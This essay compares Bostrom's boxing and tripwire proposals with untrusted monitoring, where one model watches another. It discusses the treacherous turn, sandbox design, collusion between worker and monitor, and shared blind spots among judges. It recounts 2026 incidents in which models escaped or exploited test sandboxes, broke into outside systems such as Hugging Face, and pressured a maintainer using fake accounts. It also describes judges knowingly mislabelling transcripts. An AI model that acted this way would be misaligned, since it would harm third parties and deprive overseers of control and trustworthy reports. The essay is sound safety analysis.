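# Untrusted monitoring of AI compared with the boxing and tripwire proposals of 2014

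## Two ways of guarding an AI: the 2014 proposals and models that watch models

Untrusted monitoring is a method of supervising AI in which one model checks the work of another, although the checking model might itself be unsafe. A model does a task, such as writing a program. Another model, often a copy of it, reads the result and rates how suspicious it looks, and people then examine the few cases with the worst ratings. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI was using GPT-5.4, at the time one of its most powerful models, to watch the company's own coding agents, as AiNews reported. (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools, without a person directing each step.)

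Boxing and tripwires are two older ideas that serve the same purpose. Boxing means isolating an AI so that it can affect the world only through a few controlled channels. A tripwire is an automatic test that stops or restricts an AI when it detects a sign of danger. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) described both as ways to control a machine more intelligent than any human. No such machine existed to test them on, so in his chapter on control he reasoned about how a very clever adversary might get around each method.

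### The control problem

Bostrom starts from the principal–agent problem in economics, which arises whenever one party, the principal, appoints another, the agent, to act in its interest. John Danaher, who summarised the chapter for the IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), gives the example of a buyer who has no time to view houses and hires someone to view them and negotiate. The hired person mainly wants the fee, and the buyer cannot tell how many houses that person really looked at or whether the price was the best on offer. The problem arises because the two parties' interests differ and the agent knows things that the principal does not.

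Bostrom argues that a project to build a superintelligence faces this problem twice. First, its sponsors must worry that the scientists and programmers they employ might sabotage the work or use it for their own ends. He regards this as a familiar problem with well-known remedies: background checks, version control for the software, and close oversight by several independent monitors and auditors. These remedies cost money and slow the work, so a project that believes it is in a close race may skimp on them.

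The project must also worry about the machine itself, which Bostrom calls the control problem. He thinks it needs new techniques because the usual way to learn whether to trust an agent, trying it out on small tasks first, can fail. A machine that can plan strategically, and whose goals conflict with those of its makers, has good reason to behave well while it is weak and under observation. It can drop the pretence once nobody can stop it. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn, and if he is right, a long record of good conduct in the laboratory is weak evidence of how the machine will behave after release.

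He therefore looks for methods that do not rest on such a record, and sorts them into two classes. Motivation selection tries to shape what the machine wants. Capability control tries to limit what it can do, and comes in four kinds:

- Boxing confines the machine physically and restricts the information that leaves it.
- Incentive methods place the machine in surroundings where cooperation serves its own goals better than rebellion does, for instance by handing it rewards that stop if it misbehaves.
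- Stunting holds down its intellect or its knowledge, for instance with slow hardware or a narrow set of data.
- Tripwires run tests on the machine, possibly without its knowledge, and shut it down if they pick up signs of dangerous activity.

Bostrom does not expect much from any of the four. Physical confinement is easy and seldom backfires, but he would treat it as an extra, not the main precaution. Stunting has to be strong enough that the machine cannot undo it, but not so strong that the program is useless. He recommends tripwires during development but doubts that they would contain a full superintelligence. *Superintelligence 13*, the notes for an online reading group on the book, raises the general worry that capability control mostly delays the problem, because while one project keeps its machine in a box, somebody less careful builds another without one.

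The same notes then qualify this by suggesting that a machine under control might be almost as useful as a trustworthy one, or at least useful enough to help its owners reach a safer position. They list finding uses for a malicious but constrained AI among the research projects proposed to readers. That was a side remark at the time, but it comes close to the question behind untrusted monitoring, which is how to get useful work out of a model that may not be safe.

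### What the 2014 picture took for granted

Bostrom's discussion of boxing and tripwires usually concerns a single machine. He writes that control has to succeed in the first system to reach superintelligence, and has to be in place before the system gets there. The box in chapter 9 holds one AI, though he devotes a separate chapter to worlds with several AIs of comparable strength.

The AI in the box is also far more capable than its guards. Bostrom argues against relying on a gatekeeper, the person who controls what a boxed AI may receive, say or do, because a superintelligence could persuade or trick a human into letting it out. He also doubts tripwires, because people cannot be confident that a much greater intellect would not find a way around whatever they devised.

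Since every message is a chance to manipulate somebody, the sensible course is to have few messages. Bostrom suggests a plain text line without sound or pictures, and at the extreme a machine that may answer only yes or no. This has a side effect that he had no need to dwell on. When the output is a trickle, a person can read all of it, and so the guards can be human: the programmers while the machine is under development, its owner afterwards. (The picture is not purely human. Tripwires are automatic by definition, and Bostrom allows that an automated process might score the machine's behaviour in an incentive scheme.)

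The 2014 proposals assume that the first failure may be the last. According to the preface, humanity will probably "only get one chance", because an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent anyone from replacing it or changing its goals. On that assumption, a safeguard that stops nine escapes in ten is close to worthless, and a tighter box is worth a drastic loss of usefulness.

The assumptions depend on one another. The channel should be narrow because there is only one chance, and human guards can keep up because the channel is narrow. If a system's owners want a lot of output, they have to widen the channel and change the guards.

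### A model at work and a model on watch

In December 2023, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues framed the newer approach, which they called AI control. Researchers suppose that a model is trying to get harmful work past its overseers, and look for arrangements that keep it from succeeding. Bostrom had the same suspicion, but AI control deals with models that already exist and that their developers want to keep using all day.

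A model receives a task and produces an output, which may be text, code or a command to another program. A monitor, which is a model or other program, reads the output and scores how suspicious it is. Outputs that score below some threshold go through. The rest go to an audit, which is a check by a person or another source that does not depend on the monitor's honesty. The audit can prevent harm if it happens before the output takes effect, but afterwards it can only discover harm and limit what follows. OpenAI's system of March 2026 mostly checked outputs afterwards, and the company planned to move towards blocking risky actions before they ran.

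Large deployments use several monitors in sequence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, recommends that a system that is cheap to run check everything and pass the most suspicious or unclear cases to more capable systems that cost more to run. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a similar design from October 2026, in which a quick screen is followed by a model that reviews the agent's recent reasoning and actions, and then by another agent that investigates. Very few cases reach a person. According to AiNews, OpenAI's monitoring had reviewed tens of millions of agent sessions in about five months by March 2026 and had passed roughly 1,000 conversations to people, or at most about one in ten thousand.

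Who or what should do the monitoring is the choice on which the rest of the comparison turns. There are three candidates.

Human oversight is the oldest way to guard an AI, and it is still widely wanted as the final check. But people are slow, and their attention is unreliable. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that putting a person in charge of an agent does not by itself produce oversight, because the products give that person few ways to check anything and long use of automation weakens the skills needed to check.

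A trusted model is one that its developers judge unlikely to subvert oversight. They usually trust it because it is too limited to scheme well, not because they have proof of its good character. In trusted monitoring, such a model scores the outputs of a stronger one, and the developers take its reports at face value. But a model too weak to deceive its developers may also be too weak to understand what the stronger model has done.

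An untrusted model is one capable enough that its developers cannot assume it will behave well, because they lack the evidence to rule out that it is hostile. Untrusted monitoring uses such a model as the monitor, often another instance of the model being monitored (an instance is one running copy with its own task and context). *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) reserves the method for cases where a trusted monitor can no longer follow the monitored model's reasoning. An untrusted monitor can understand the work, but there is a risk of collusion, in which the monitor knowingly fails to report what it was asked to report, to the benefit of the model it watches.

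In his chapter, Bostrom kept the two agency problems separate and listed independent monitors and auditors as a remedy for disloyal employees, not for disloyal machines. The newer work applies the employee remedies to machines as well. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends treating a model much like an untrusted insider, with limits on access, logs, audits and monitoring for unusual behaviour. It adds that a model's access can be narrower than an employee's, because a model will probably do more specialised work.

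I think the treacherous turn only partly defeats monitoring by a model, as it would only partly defeat a human auditor in the same position. A monitor that scores each output as it comes does not rely on the worker's past conduct, so a worker that turns bad on its thousandth task still has to get that output past the monitor. The argument does apply to an untrusted monitor, though, because its developers have to judge it by how it reported in tests, and a treacherous monitor would give good reports in tests.

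### More than people can read

By 2026, the systems that companies ran had little in common with the machine with the narrow text line. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes agents that browse the internet, write and run code, and work with other agents. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that the share of agents' tools that take actions, such as editing files, running code or making payments, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

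Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic's staff used heavily from early 2026 for research, model training and security, sometimes without frequent human contact. The model could do many tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days. Although it could not manage access permissions, Anthropic concluded that it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions under consideration, and that limits on its access could not rule out any of the dangers by themselves. A company that wants this much work from a model has already given up most of the restrictions that boxing relies on, so it needs other safeguards.

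It is not practical for people to read everything that AI agents write. After a group of agents running at OpenAI attacked the software platform Hugging Face in 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated what they had done. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long. A token is a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read one transcript of a million tokens, and more than thirty working years to read 1,300 of them. METR's investigators handed much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, and spent about $400,000 on it. They were examining a single incident after the fact, and they already knew that something had gone wrong.

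The incident also bears on the belief that people will get only one chance to contain an AI. Agents did break out, and people were able to study the episode afterwards and tighten their defences. Bostrom's warning was about superintelligence, not the models of 2026, so the incident does not refute it. But for the present, a monitor that catches most attempts is worth having, and it makes sense to ask how many it catches.

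### An example with numbers

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a company's AI agents produce 100,000 exchanges a week, each consisting of one request and everything the agent writes and does in response. Three of these exchanges are harmful. The monitor flags 90% of harmful exchanges (its recall) and 1% of harmless ones (its false alarm rate).

Each week the monitor flags an average of 2.7 of the three harmful exchanges and about 1,000 of the harmless ones. The staff therefore have roughly 1,000 exchanges to read instead of 100,000, and two or three of them are harmful. This assumes that the monitor reports what it finds. If it is a copy of the agents it watches and the copies collude, its recall could be far below 90%, even if it did well in tests.

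## Boxing: isolating one system, then and now

Boxing limits what an AI can do, whereas monitoring evaluates what it has already done. Boxing does not depend on the AI being honest. Bostrom divides it into physical containment, which keeps the machine from acting directly on its surroundings, and informational containment, which limits what it can send out through the channels its owners leave open. A gatekeeper controls those channels.

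### How the 2014 box works

Under physical containment, the machine gets no robotic arms or other devices for acting on the world outside the box. It gets none inside the box either, since it might use them to build something that breaks out. Bostrom would also surround the hardware with a metal mesh to block radio signals, because even a computer with no transmitter can give off radio waves from the currents in its circuits. He points out that a designer could easily have overlooked this. A superintelligence could know of other gaps that no person has thought of.

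Informational containment restricts the messages a machine can send, because a machine that can write to people can get them to act for it, even if it cannot act physically itself. Bostrom's version cuts the machine off from the internet and every other network, leaving only a channel for plain text or yes-or-no answers.

Information theory can measure how narrow that is. A choice among *n* equally likely answers carries log₂ *n* bits, so a yes or no carries one bit and a choice from a list of 1,024 answers carries ten. Claude Shannon, who founded the field, estimated that English text carries roughly one bit per letter, which puts a page of 3,000 letters at about 3,000 bits. The author of a page can search an enormous number of possible messages for the one most likely to move a particular reader, while a machine limited to yes or no has only two to choose from. But the bits add up over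 a conversation. After twenty yes-or-no questions, the machine has chosen one of 2²⁰ (about a million) possible sequences of answers, so limiting each answer does little unless the number of questions is also limited.

Even if every other precaution holds, the box can still fail because the gatekeeper has the authority to open it. A machine trying to get out could look for whatever would persuade that person, such as a promise of treatment for a sick relative or a plausible argument that a rival's less careful machine is days from completion. If the gatekeeper refused, the machine could try again the next day, using what it had learned.

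Bostrom had already worked through these problems with two Oxford colleagues, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), they examine oracles, AIs that act only by answering questions. They conclude that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but "still remains potentially dangerous", and Bostrom was no more hopeful two years later.

### The AI-box role-plays

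In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, was arguing on a mailing list with people who were sure that no machine could talk them into releasing it. Nobody could test a gatekeeper against a superintelligence, so he offered to play the machine himself.

Under Yudkowsky's published rules, the two players talked by text for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could resist by any means, including bad arguments, flat refusal and dropping out of character, but had to keep talking. Yudkowsky could not offer real money or favours, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release did not count. Both players agreed to reveal only the outcome afterwards.

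Yudkowsky played two games that year, and both gatekeepers announced that they had let him out. He later played three more against people who staked much larger sums, in the thousands of dollars. By his own account he won one of these and lost two, then stopped, having been let out in three of his five games.

These five games are weak evidence. The gatekeepers were volunteers, and even in a random sample, three releases out of five would be compatible with a true release rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Because the transcripts are secret, nobody else can tell what persuaded the three who gave in, or whether it would persuade someone with training, a colleague in the room and a real danger to consider. A gatekeeper who gave in lost a bet at most. Yudkowsky was also only a human playing a superintelligence, so his two defeats don't show that a gatekeeper could contain a real one.

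The games support the modest claim that people can be certain words on a screen will not persuade them, and be wrong. That was enough to make a human gatekeeper look like a poor final safeguard.

### What a tight box costs

Suppose a laboratory wants a boxed machine to design a drug. If the machine can write a ten-page protocol, the chemists get what they need, but the text may also be designed to manipulate them. If it can only answer yes or no, the chemists are much safer but have to think of the drug themselves. Much of the value of an intelligent machine comes from telling people things they would not have thought to ask, and a narrow channel prevents that. A laboratory with competitors would notice this loss every day, but it would not see the benefit of the box as long as nothing went wrong.

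*Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), by Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke, describes an option between these extremes, a low-bandwidth oracle that picks its answer from a short list people have written beforehand. People then check the answer, reward the machine according to how good it was, and end the episode. The designers give the machine a goal limited to that reward, so it gains nothing from an answer that would gradually help bring about its release. The chemists, for instance, might list 1,000 compounds and ask which will do best in a certain laboratory test. The answer would carry about ten bits of information, and they could score it by running the test.

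This design gives up a lot, because people have to write the list, so a good answer must already be on it, and they need a way to check the choice. It also depends on the machine having the short-sighted goal that its builders intended. That is a matter of motivation selection, and boxing can't guarantee it. Finding suitable questions takes work too. In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes on the forum LessWrong for good questions to put to such oracles.

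A low-bandwidth oracle could choose a compound, but it could not repair a large program, because that requires reading files, changing many lines, running the result and trying again. Companies wanted this kind of work, so they gave their models tools and a high-bandwidth channel.

### Sandboxes around working agents

Long before 2014, software engineers used a milder version of the box called a sandbox, a set of technical limits on what a program can reach while it runs. AI companies now put their agents in sandboxes. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes the usual settings for Codex, the company's coding agent. Commands the agent runs may change files in its current project, except for certain settings and records. They may read most of the other files that the user can read, because software under development depends on material stored elsewhere on the machine. They have no network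 access unless the user grants it.

OpenAI acknowledges that each setting has drawbacks. Broad read access may expose private files, including some that hold passwords or access keys. Blocking network access stops commands from uploading those files, but it also stops them from downloading software the task requires. Codex runs on the user's own machine because moving the whole job to a separate, sealed environment would force many developers to rebuild their working set-up there. Harmful actions remain possible within the limits, and OpenAI relies on the model's training to make them unlikely.

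Anthropic also uses sandboxes during training, during testing, and when its own staff use the model, according to its April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. The assessment groups sandboxes with other measures that can block an action, including automatic classifiers, AI-assisted review of code changes, and protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

To protect the weights, Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold them, a measure it announced in 2025. This is informational containment on a different scale from Bostrom's. In a hypothetical case where the weights took up a terabyte and at most a megabyte could leave each second, copying them out would take more than eleven days, which would give security staff time to notice. Such a limit can hinder theft of the model, whether by outsiders or by the model itself, but it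 doesn't prevent the model from persuading people, because a megabyte holds more than 100,000 words.

Anthropic also warned in the April assessment that Mythos Preview's skill at programming and computer security made it better than earlier models at working around restrictions. Anthropic had also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed a significant danger with a model of that ability, but it wrote that the same standard of care would be insufficient for more capable models.

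### Models that reached real systems

In July 2026, several OpenAI models were taking a test of hacking skill. They ran without the usual safeguards because the company meant them to stay inside a sandbox, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. They escaped the sandbox through a software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for a solution to the test.

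The models had been outside the sandbox for more than 30 hours when they breached Hugging Face, going by the timings in Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, OpenAI's security team noticed its models behaving oddly, and Hugging Face's staff and agents separately detected the intrusion on their own systems and stopped it. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, five days before OpenAI's statement.

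That statement led Anthropic to go through its own records. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. According to TechSpot, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which this had happened. The models were playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which the player hunts for hidden data in a practice system. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.

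An ordinary mistake between two companies had left the box open, so these models did not have to break out. The people running the tests believed it was closed, and nobody discovered the mistake until the review. Any model that tried the connection could have found the gap. Bostrom worried about gaps that only a superintelligence could find, and he had no reason to dwell on mistakes of this kind.

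Anthropic's account of the cause changed over the following weeks. The Decoder reported that the company at first blamed operational error and argued that the models had reasonably believed the real systems were simulated. One of the three models involved did realise that its target was outside the exercise, and it stopped without being told to. By 9 September Anthropic had found a fourth incident and concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It classed this as misaligned behaviour. It also engaged METR to investigate independently, with access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents.

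Both explanations can be partly true, and together they show a problem with testing in a box. Testers tell a model that nothing it does is real so that it will show what it can do. If the box turns out to be open, they have encouraged the model to attack any system it can reach.

In a similar case, a model Meta was developing hacked a third party's system after an outside testing company misconfigured the test, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office.

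The UK AI Security Institute reported a different kind of failure on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 access to the internet, so the model did not have to escape confinement. The model still took a series of unauthorised actions. The institute later reported that these included submitting malicious code to a real software project and creating fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. The 2014 discussion expected a confined machine to try to manipulate its gatekeeper, but this model targeted a stranger who had no part in the test and no training in how to resist.

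On 20 September another OpenAI model reached the internet during training, this time because of a faulty setting, and contacted an outside chatbot. This happened even though OpenAI had spent the two months since the Hugging Face incident strengthening its isolation measures. The company's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, as Business Today reported, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still in progress.

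### Cutting the connection

OpenAI had described that work in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). What the company calls workload isolation requires a stronger sandbox than before for any job that runs code written by a model and for software that a model's output might compromise. Network isolation keeps the riskier jobs off the internet. OpenAI designed these controls so that a single breach would not give a model access to the internet or to other internal networks.

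Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could resume. In mid-August, a significant number of jobs involving Astra, its most capable model family, were still waiting. OpenAI described the result as "great cost and delays to frontier research".

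Some connections stayed open because the research systems needed them for measurements, logs and authentication. OpenAI then used a lot of computing power for red-teaming, in which its own agents attacked the defences to find weak points. Business Standard reported that the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still had limited internet access.

On 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI announced a simpler rule, which it repeated in November, that it would train its frontier models without live internet access. The agents keep their browsers, code environments and other tools that training requires, but they browse an "offline world" of stored web pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI means to keep the rule until its other safeguards justify wider access, but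 it has not explained what improvement would be enough.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that Anthropic had begun to restrict internet access for its newest models two weeks earlier. The same article explains why the companies had not disconnected their models before. A security engineer at OpenAI, writing anonymously in September, complained that nearly every post of his drew five to ten replies telling him to disconnect the models. He answered that training uses many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers constantly build and change the training environments.

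Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had also objected that separating AI data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the gain in safety would justify the burden for a company that did it alone. His doubt resembles the old worry about capability control, that a careful project takes on the burden while a careless one goes ahead. OpenAI's stored copy of the web reduces the burden, since models can still practise tasks that involve browsing. But a stored page cannot react as a live website does, and the company will eventually want to release an agent that works on live websites.

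### From the main defence to one layer

The rule on training brings back much of the 2014 box, but only for part of a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes three stages: research, practical use by employees, and use by customers. During research, when the company knows least about how a new model will behave, it relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring. In the two later stages, the model gets wider access, and the company relies more on the model's training and on other controls.

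OpenAI also wrote there that the Hugging Face incident "showed why we should not rely on sandboxing alone". In that test, and in the tests where Claude models reached real systems through an open connection, the companies had deliberately switched off other safeguards because they expected isolation to contain whatever happened. They were using the sandbox as the main defence around a sealed system, much as Bostrom's box was supposed to work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that, judging by later tests, the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. This is the company's own estimate, made with hindsight, but it fits the view that isolation failed where other safeguards supported it least.

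Another layer is the model's own disposition to stay within limits. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, and planted tempting targets in the systems around each task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but Bostrom's treacherous turn is a reason to question evidence from tests of conduct, because a model that recognised the trap would also leave the targets alone.

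In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued against relying on layers of safeguards. He was discussing an internal OpenAI model that the company had taken offline in the summer of 2026 after the model worked around its restrictions. He welcomed the new safeguards as an addition, but argued that if a model will get around its instructions whenever that helps to finish a task, catching each attempt won't work for long, because the attempts will get better. Bostrom would probably have agreed, since he saw capability control mainly as a temporary measure until people had worked out how to give the machine the right goals.

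The companies have not solved that problem, and they are already using the models. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) lists hardened sandboxes, real-time monitoring and stricter training controls among Anthropic's changes after its incidents. An agent's harmful commands can leave a sandbox through the same openings as its useful ones, and the sandbox cannot distinguish between them, so something else has to check what the agent does.

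## Who does the watching: people, a weaker model or an equal one

A watcher has to interpret what it reads, whereas a sandbox only has to enforce a rule. The watcher must understand the work well enough to notice when something is wrong, keep pace with the agents, resist persuasion in the text it reads, and give the people who rely on it some reason to trust its reports. Neither people nor models do all four well.

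| | People | A weaker, trusted model | An equal, untrusted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the work | Deep for a specialist with time, shallow for someone skimming | Good for routine work, worse as the worker gets stronger | About as good as the worker's own |
| Speed and cost | Slow and expensive | Fast, and cheap enough to read everything | Fast, but expensive if it reads everything |
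| Openness to persuasion | Can tire, sympathise or lose an argument | Does not tire, but may accept an excuse it cannot check | Sees through more excuses, but may share the worker's reasoning |
| Reason to trust it | A known history, and a career to lose | Probably too weak to deceive anyone for long | Mostly its conduct in tests |

Models can review transcripts much faster than people can. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic, after finding that its models had entered real systems during tests, searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A simple scan for web addresses and other signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A person spending one minute on each would need more than 75 years of full-time work.

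People and model monitors each have advantages in resisting persuasion. Yudkowsky's volunteers showed that a confined adversary can persuade a person. Operators can restart a model for every case, so that nobody wears it down over a week, and can show it only the worker's actions, without the worker's explanations. But text that misleads one copy of a model will probably mislead every copy, whereas ten human reviewers have different blind spots.

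### Trust that rests on weakness

The usual case for trusting a monitor starts from measurements of what the model can do, because developers cannot yet reliably check its values.

To betray its developers for long, a monitor would have to work out what it was guarding, choose which harmful outputs to let through, keep that choice out of any reasoning that people might read, and still do well whenever someone tested it. Developers can instruct a model to attempt these things and count how often it succeeds. If it fails badly when told to try, it will probably also fail when acting for its own reasons. A model might fail these tests on purpose, but doing so convincingly takes much of the same skill, so this is a serious concern mainly with the strongest models.

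METR ran into this difficulty in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of sabotage. Anthropic had claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR said it was "uncertain" about that claim. It also objected that Anthropic's main evidence for the limits on the model's ability to work independently was a small survey of Anthropic employees, which METR did not expect to catch dangerous new abilities reliably.

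The worry with a weak monitor is that it cannot follow the work. Joshua Engels and colleagues tried to measure this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) by having models of different strengths play four games in which an overseer tries to get the better of a stronger opponent. They rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in eleven. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, and allowing for intermediate overseers where these helped, they estimated that oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in a debate game and 9% to 14% of the time in the other three games, one of which involved a flaw planted in a program.

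These games are stand-ins for the review of real work, and the spread in their results suggests that the task matters as much as the capability gap. Checking work is often easier than doing it, so a monitor that could not have written a program may still detect that the program sends a password to a stranger. It is much less likely to detect that a subtle choice in an experiment has biased the result, and agents at AI companies increasingly do this kind of work.

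Some invented figures show what a developer gains and risks by choosing the stronger monitor. Suppose a company's agents produce three harmful exchanges a week, or 156 a year. A trusted monitor catches 60% of them, about 94. An untrusted monitor catches 90% if it is loyal and none if it is disloyal, and the company puts the chance of disloyalty at 10%. On average the untrusted monitor catches 0.9 × 0.9 × 156, or about 126. By that measure it is the better choice as long as the chance of disloyalty is below one in three.

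However, the average does not show how the misses are distributed. The trusted monitor catches some sabotage and misses some, so within a few weeks the company would know that its agents were misbehaving and could act. A disloyal monitor misses everything, so the company sees a clean record. If the main fear is a long run of undetected sabotage, a developer might reasonably prefer the weaker, trusted monitor even when the chance of disloyalty in the other is only 10%.

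The company could also run both monitors and audit whatever either flags. If their misses are independent, together they catch 96% of harmful exchanges when the untrusted monitor is loyal and 60% when it is not, but they also raise more false alarms. Another way to narrow the gap is to promote a stronger model to trusted status. Trusted models were trusted because they were weak, so with each promotion the developers need more evidence of another kind that the model can be trusted.

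### Honest error and disloyalty

A monitor can give a harmful output a low score because it did not recognise the harm, or it can recognise the harm and give a low score anyway, which is collusion. The record looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Developers can measure honest error by testing the monitor on cases whose answers they already know, and they can reduce it with better instructions, more computing time or a second opinion. These tests may not reveal collusion, because a disloyal monitor could answer all the known cases correctly.

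Many failures of automated checking have nothing to do with loyalty. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary that appeared the day after the company's own document, mentions a gap in Anthropic's classifiers for chemical and biological risks that the company took eleven months to notice. These classifiers only sort text into categories and have no loyalties. The AI agent that Anthropic used to speed up its first search for models that had reached real systems also missed a set of relevant transcripts. Staff came across the missing set in August while assembling material for METR, and it contained the fourth incident.

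Disloyalty is harder to document outside the laboratory. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues found frontier models that, when acting as judges, knowingly mislabelled transcripts to shape what happened later, but this was in a simulated scenario that the experimenters had built. Anthropic's filing to go public goes a little further. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, the company told investors that AI systems assigned to assess other models had exhibited misaligned behaviour. The article does not give a frequency, so the statement establishes that the problem exists but gives little indication of its size.

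Some monitoring failures fall between collusion and random error. Anthropic named motivated reasoning as one of two alignment problems behind its models' attacks on real systems, because the models had favoured the interpretation of the evidence that let them finish the task. A monitor with the same habit might reason its way to approving a doubtful action. This would not be collusion in the strict sense, because the monitor would not knowingly be withholding anything. But its errors would all favour the worker, so they would do more damage than random ones.

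### Models that grade their own kind

Companies often use language models to grade answers, and researchers have studied those graders closely. The studies offer little evidence about deliberate betrayal, but they are informative about bias, which matters because untrusted monitoring often has a model review the work of another copy of itself.

Dipika Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to rate actions for correctness and risk on four sets of coding and tool-use tasks. Models were more lenient, and more often failed to report risky actions, when the action appeared earlier in the conversation as their own work than when a user presented it afresh. Merely telling the monitor that it had written the action did not produce the effect. This is fairly good news for untrusted monitoring, which normally runs the monitor as a separate instance with its own context,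 but it is a warning against relying on an agent to check itself at the end of a job.

A model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using problems in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming whose answers they could verify. Much of the self-preference they found in capable models was legitimate because the model's own answer was better, and models that were good at a task were also good at judging it. But when a strong model got a problem wrong, it preferred its own wrong answer more strongly than a weaker model did. Letting the judge reason at length before giving a verdict reduced this harmful bias.

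In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Lianmin Zheng and colleagues compared models' verdicts with people's. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than people did, and an early version of Claude gave its own a win rate about 25 points higher, but the researchers had too little data to be sure of the cause. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and other models 73.5% of the time. When they trained models to recognise their own writing better, the models' preference for it also grew.

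Replacing the copy with another company's model removes the most obvious form of this bias, but the two models may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If models picked wrong answers at random, two models would agree in a third of such cases on questions with four options. Models from the same company made more similar errors. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

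Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two good models will often agree just because both are right, so the researchers needed a measure that discounts this. They used

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two models of the same accuracy would reach if their errors were unrelated. Two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions would both be right in 64% of cases and would pick the same wrong answer in about 1.3%, which makes 65.3% by chance. If they in fact agree 80% of the time, κ is about 0.42. The researchers found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them on this measure, and that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike.

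A second monitor is much less useful if its misses are correlated with the first's. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful outputs and their misses are independent, 1% of harmful outputs get past both. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, that share rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%.

These results don't carry over directly to sabotage. They mostly concern errors that the worker made unknowingly, where a similar monitor is likely to share the misconception. A worker that plants a flaw deliberately knows it is there, and a monitor of equal ability has a fair chance of understanding it too. Shared blind spots are probably a bigger problem for catching the many small faults in an agent's ordinary work, including safety research, than for catching an outright attack.

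### OpenAI's monitors of July and August 2026

OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring after it took an internal model offline for working around its restrictions. Its earlier controls mostly judged one action at a time, but an agent that works for hours or days can take many steps that look acceptable individually and add up to something nobody would approve. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a new monitor that reads the agent's whole trajectory, meaning everything it has done so far. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

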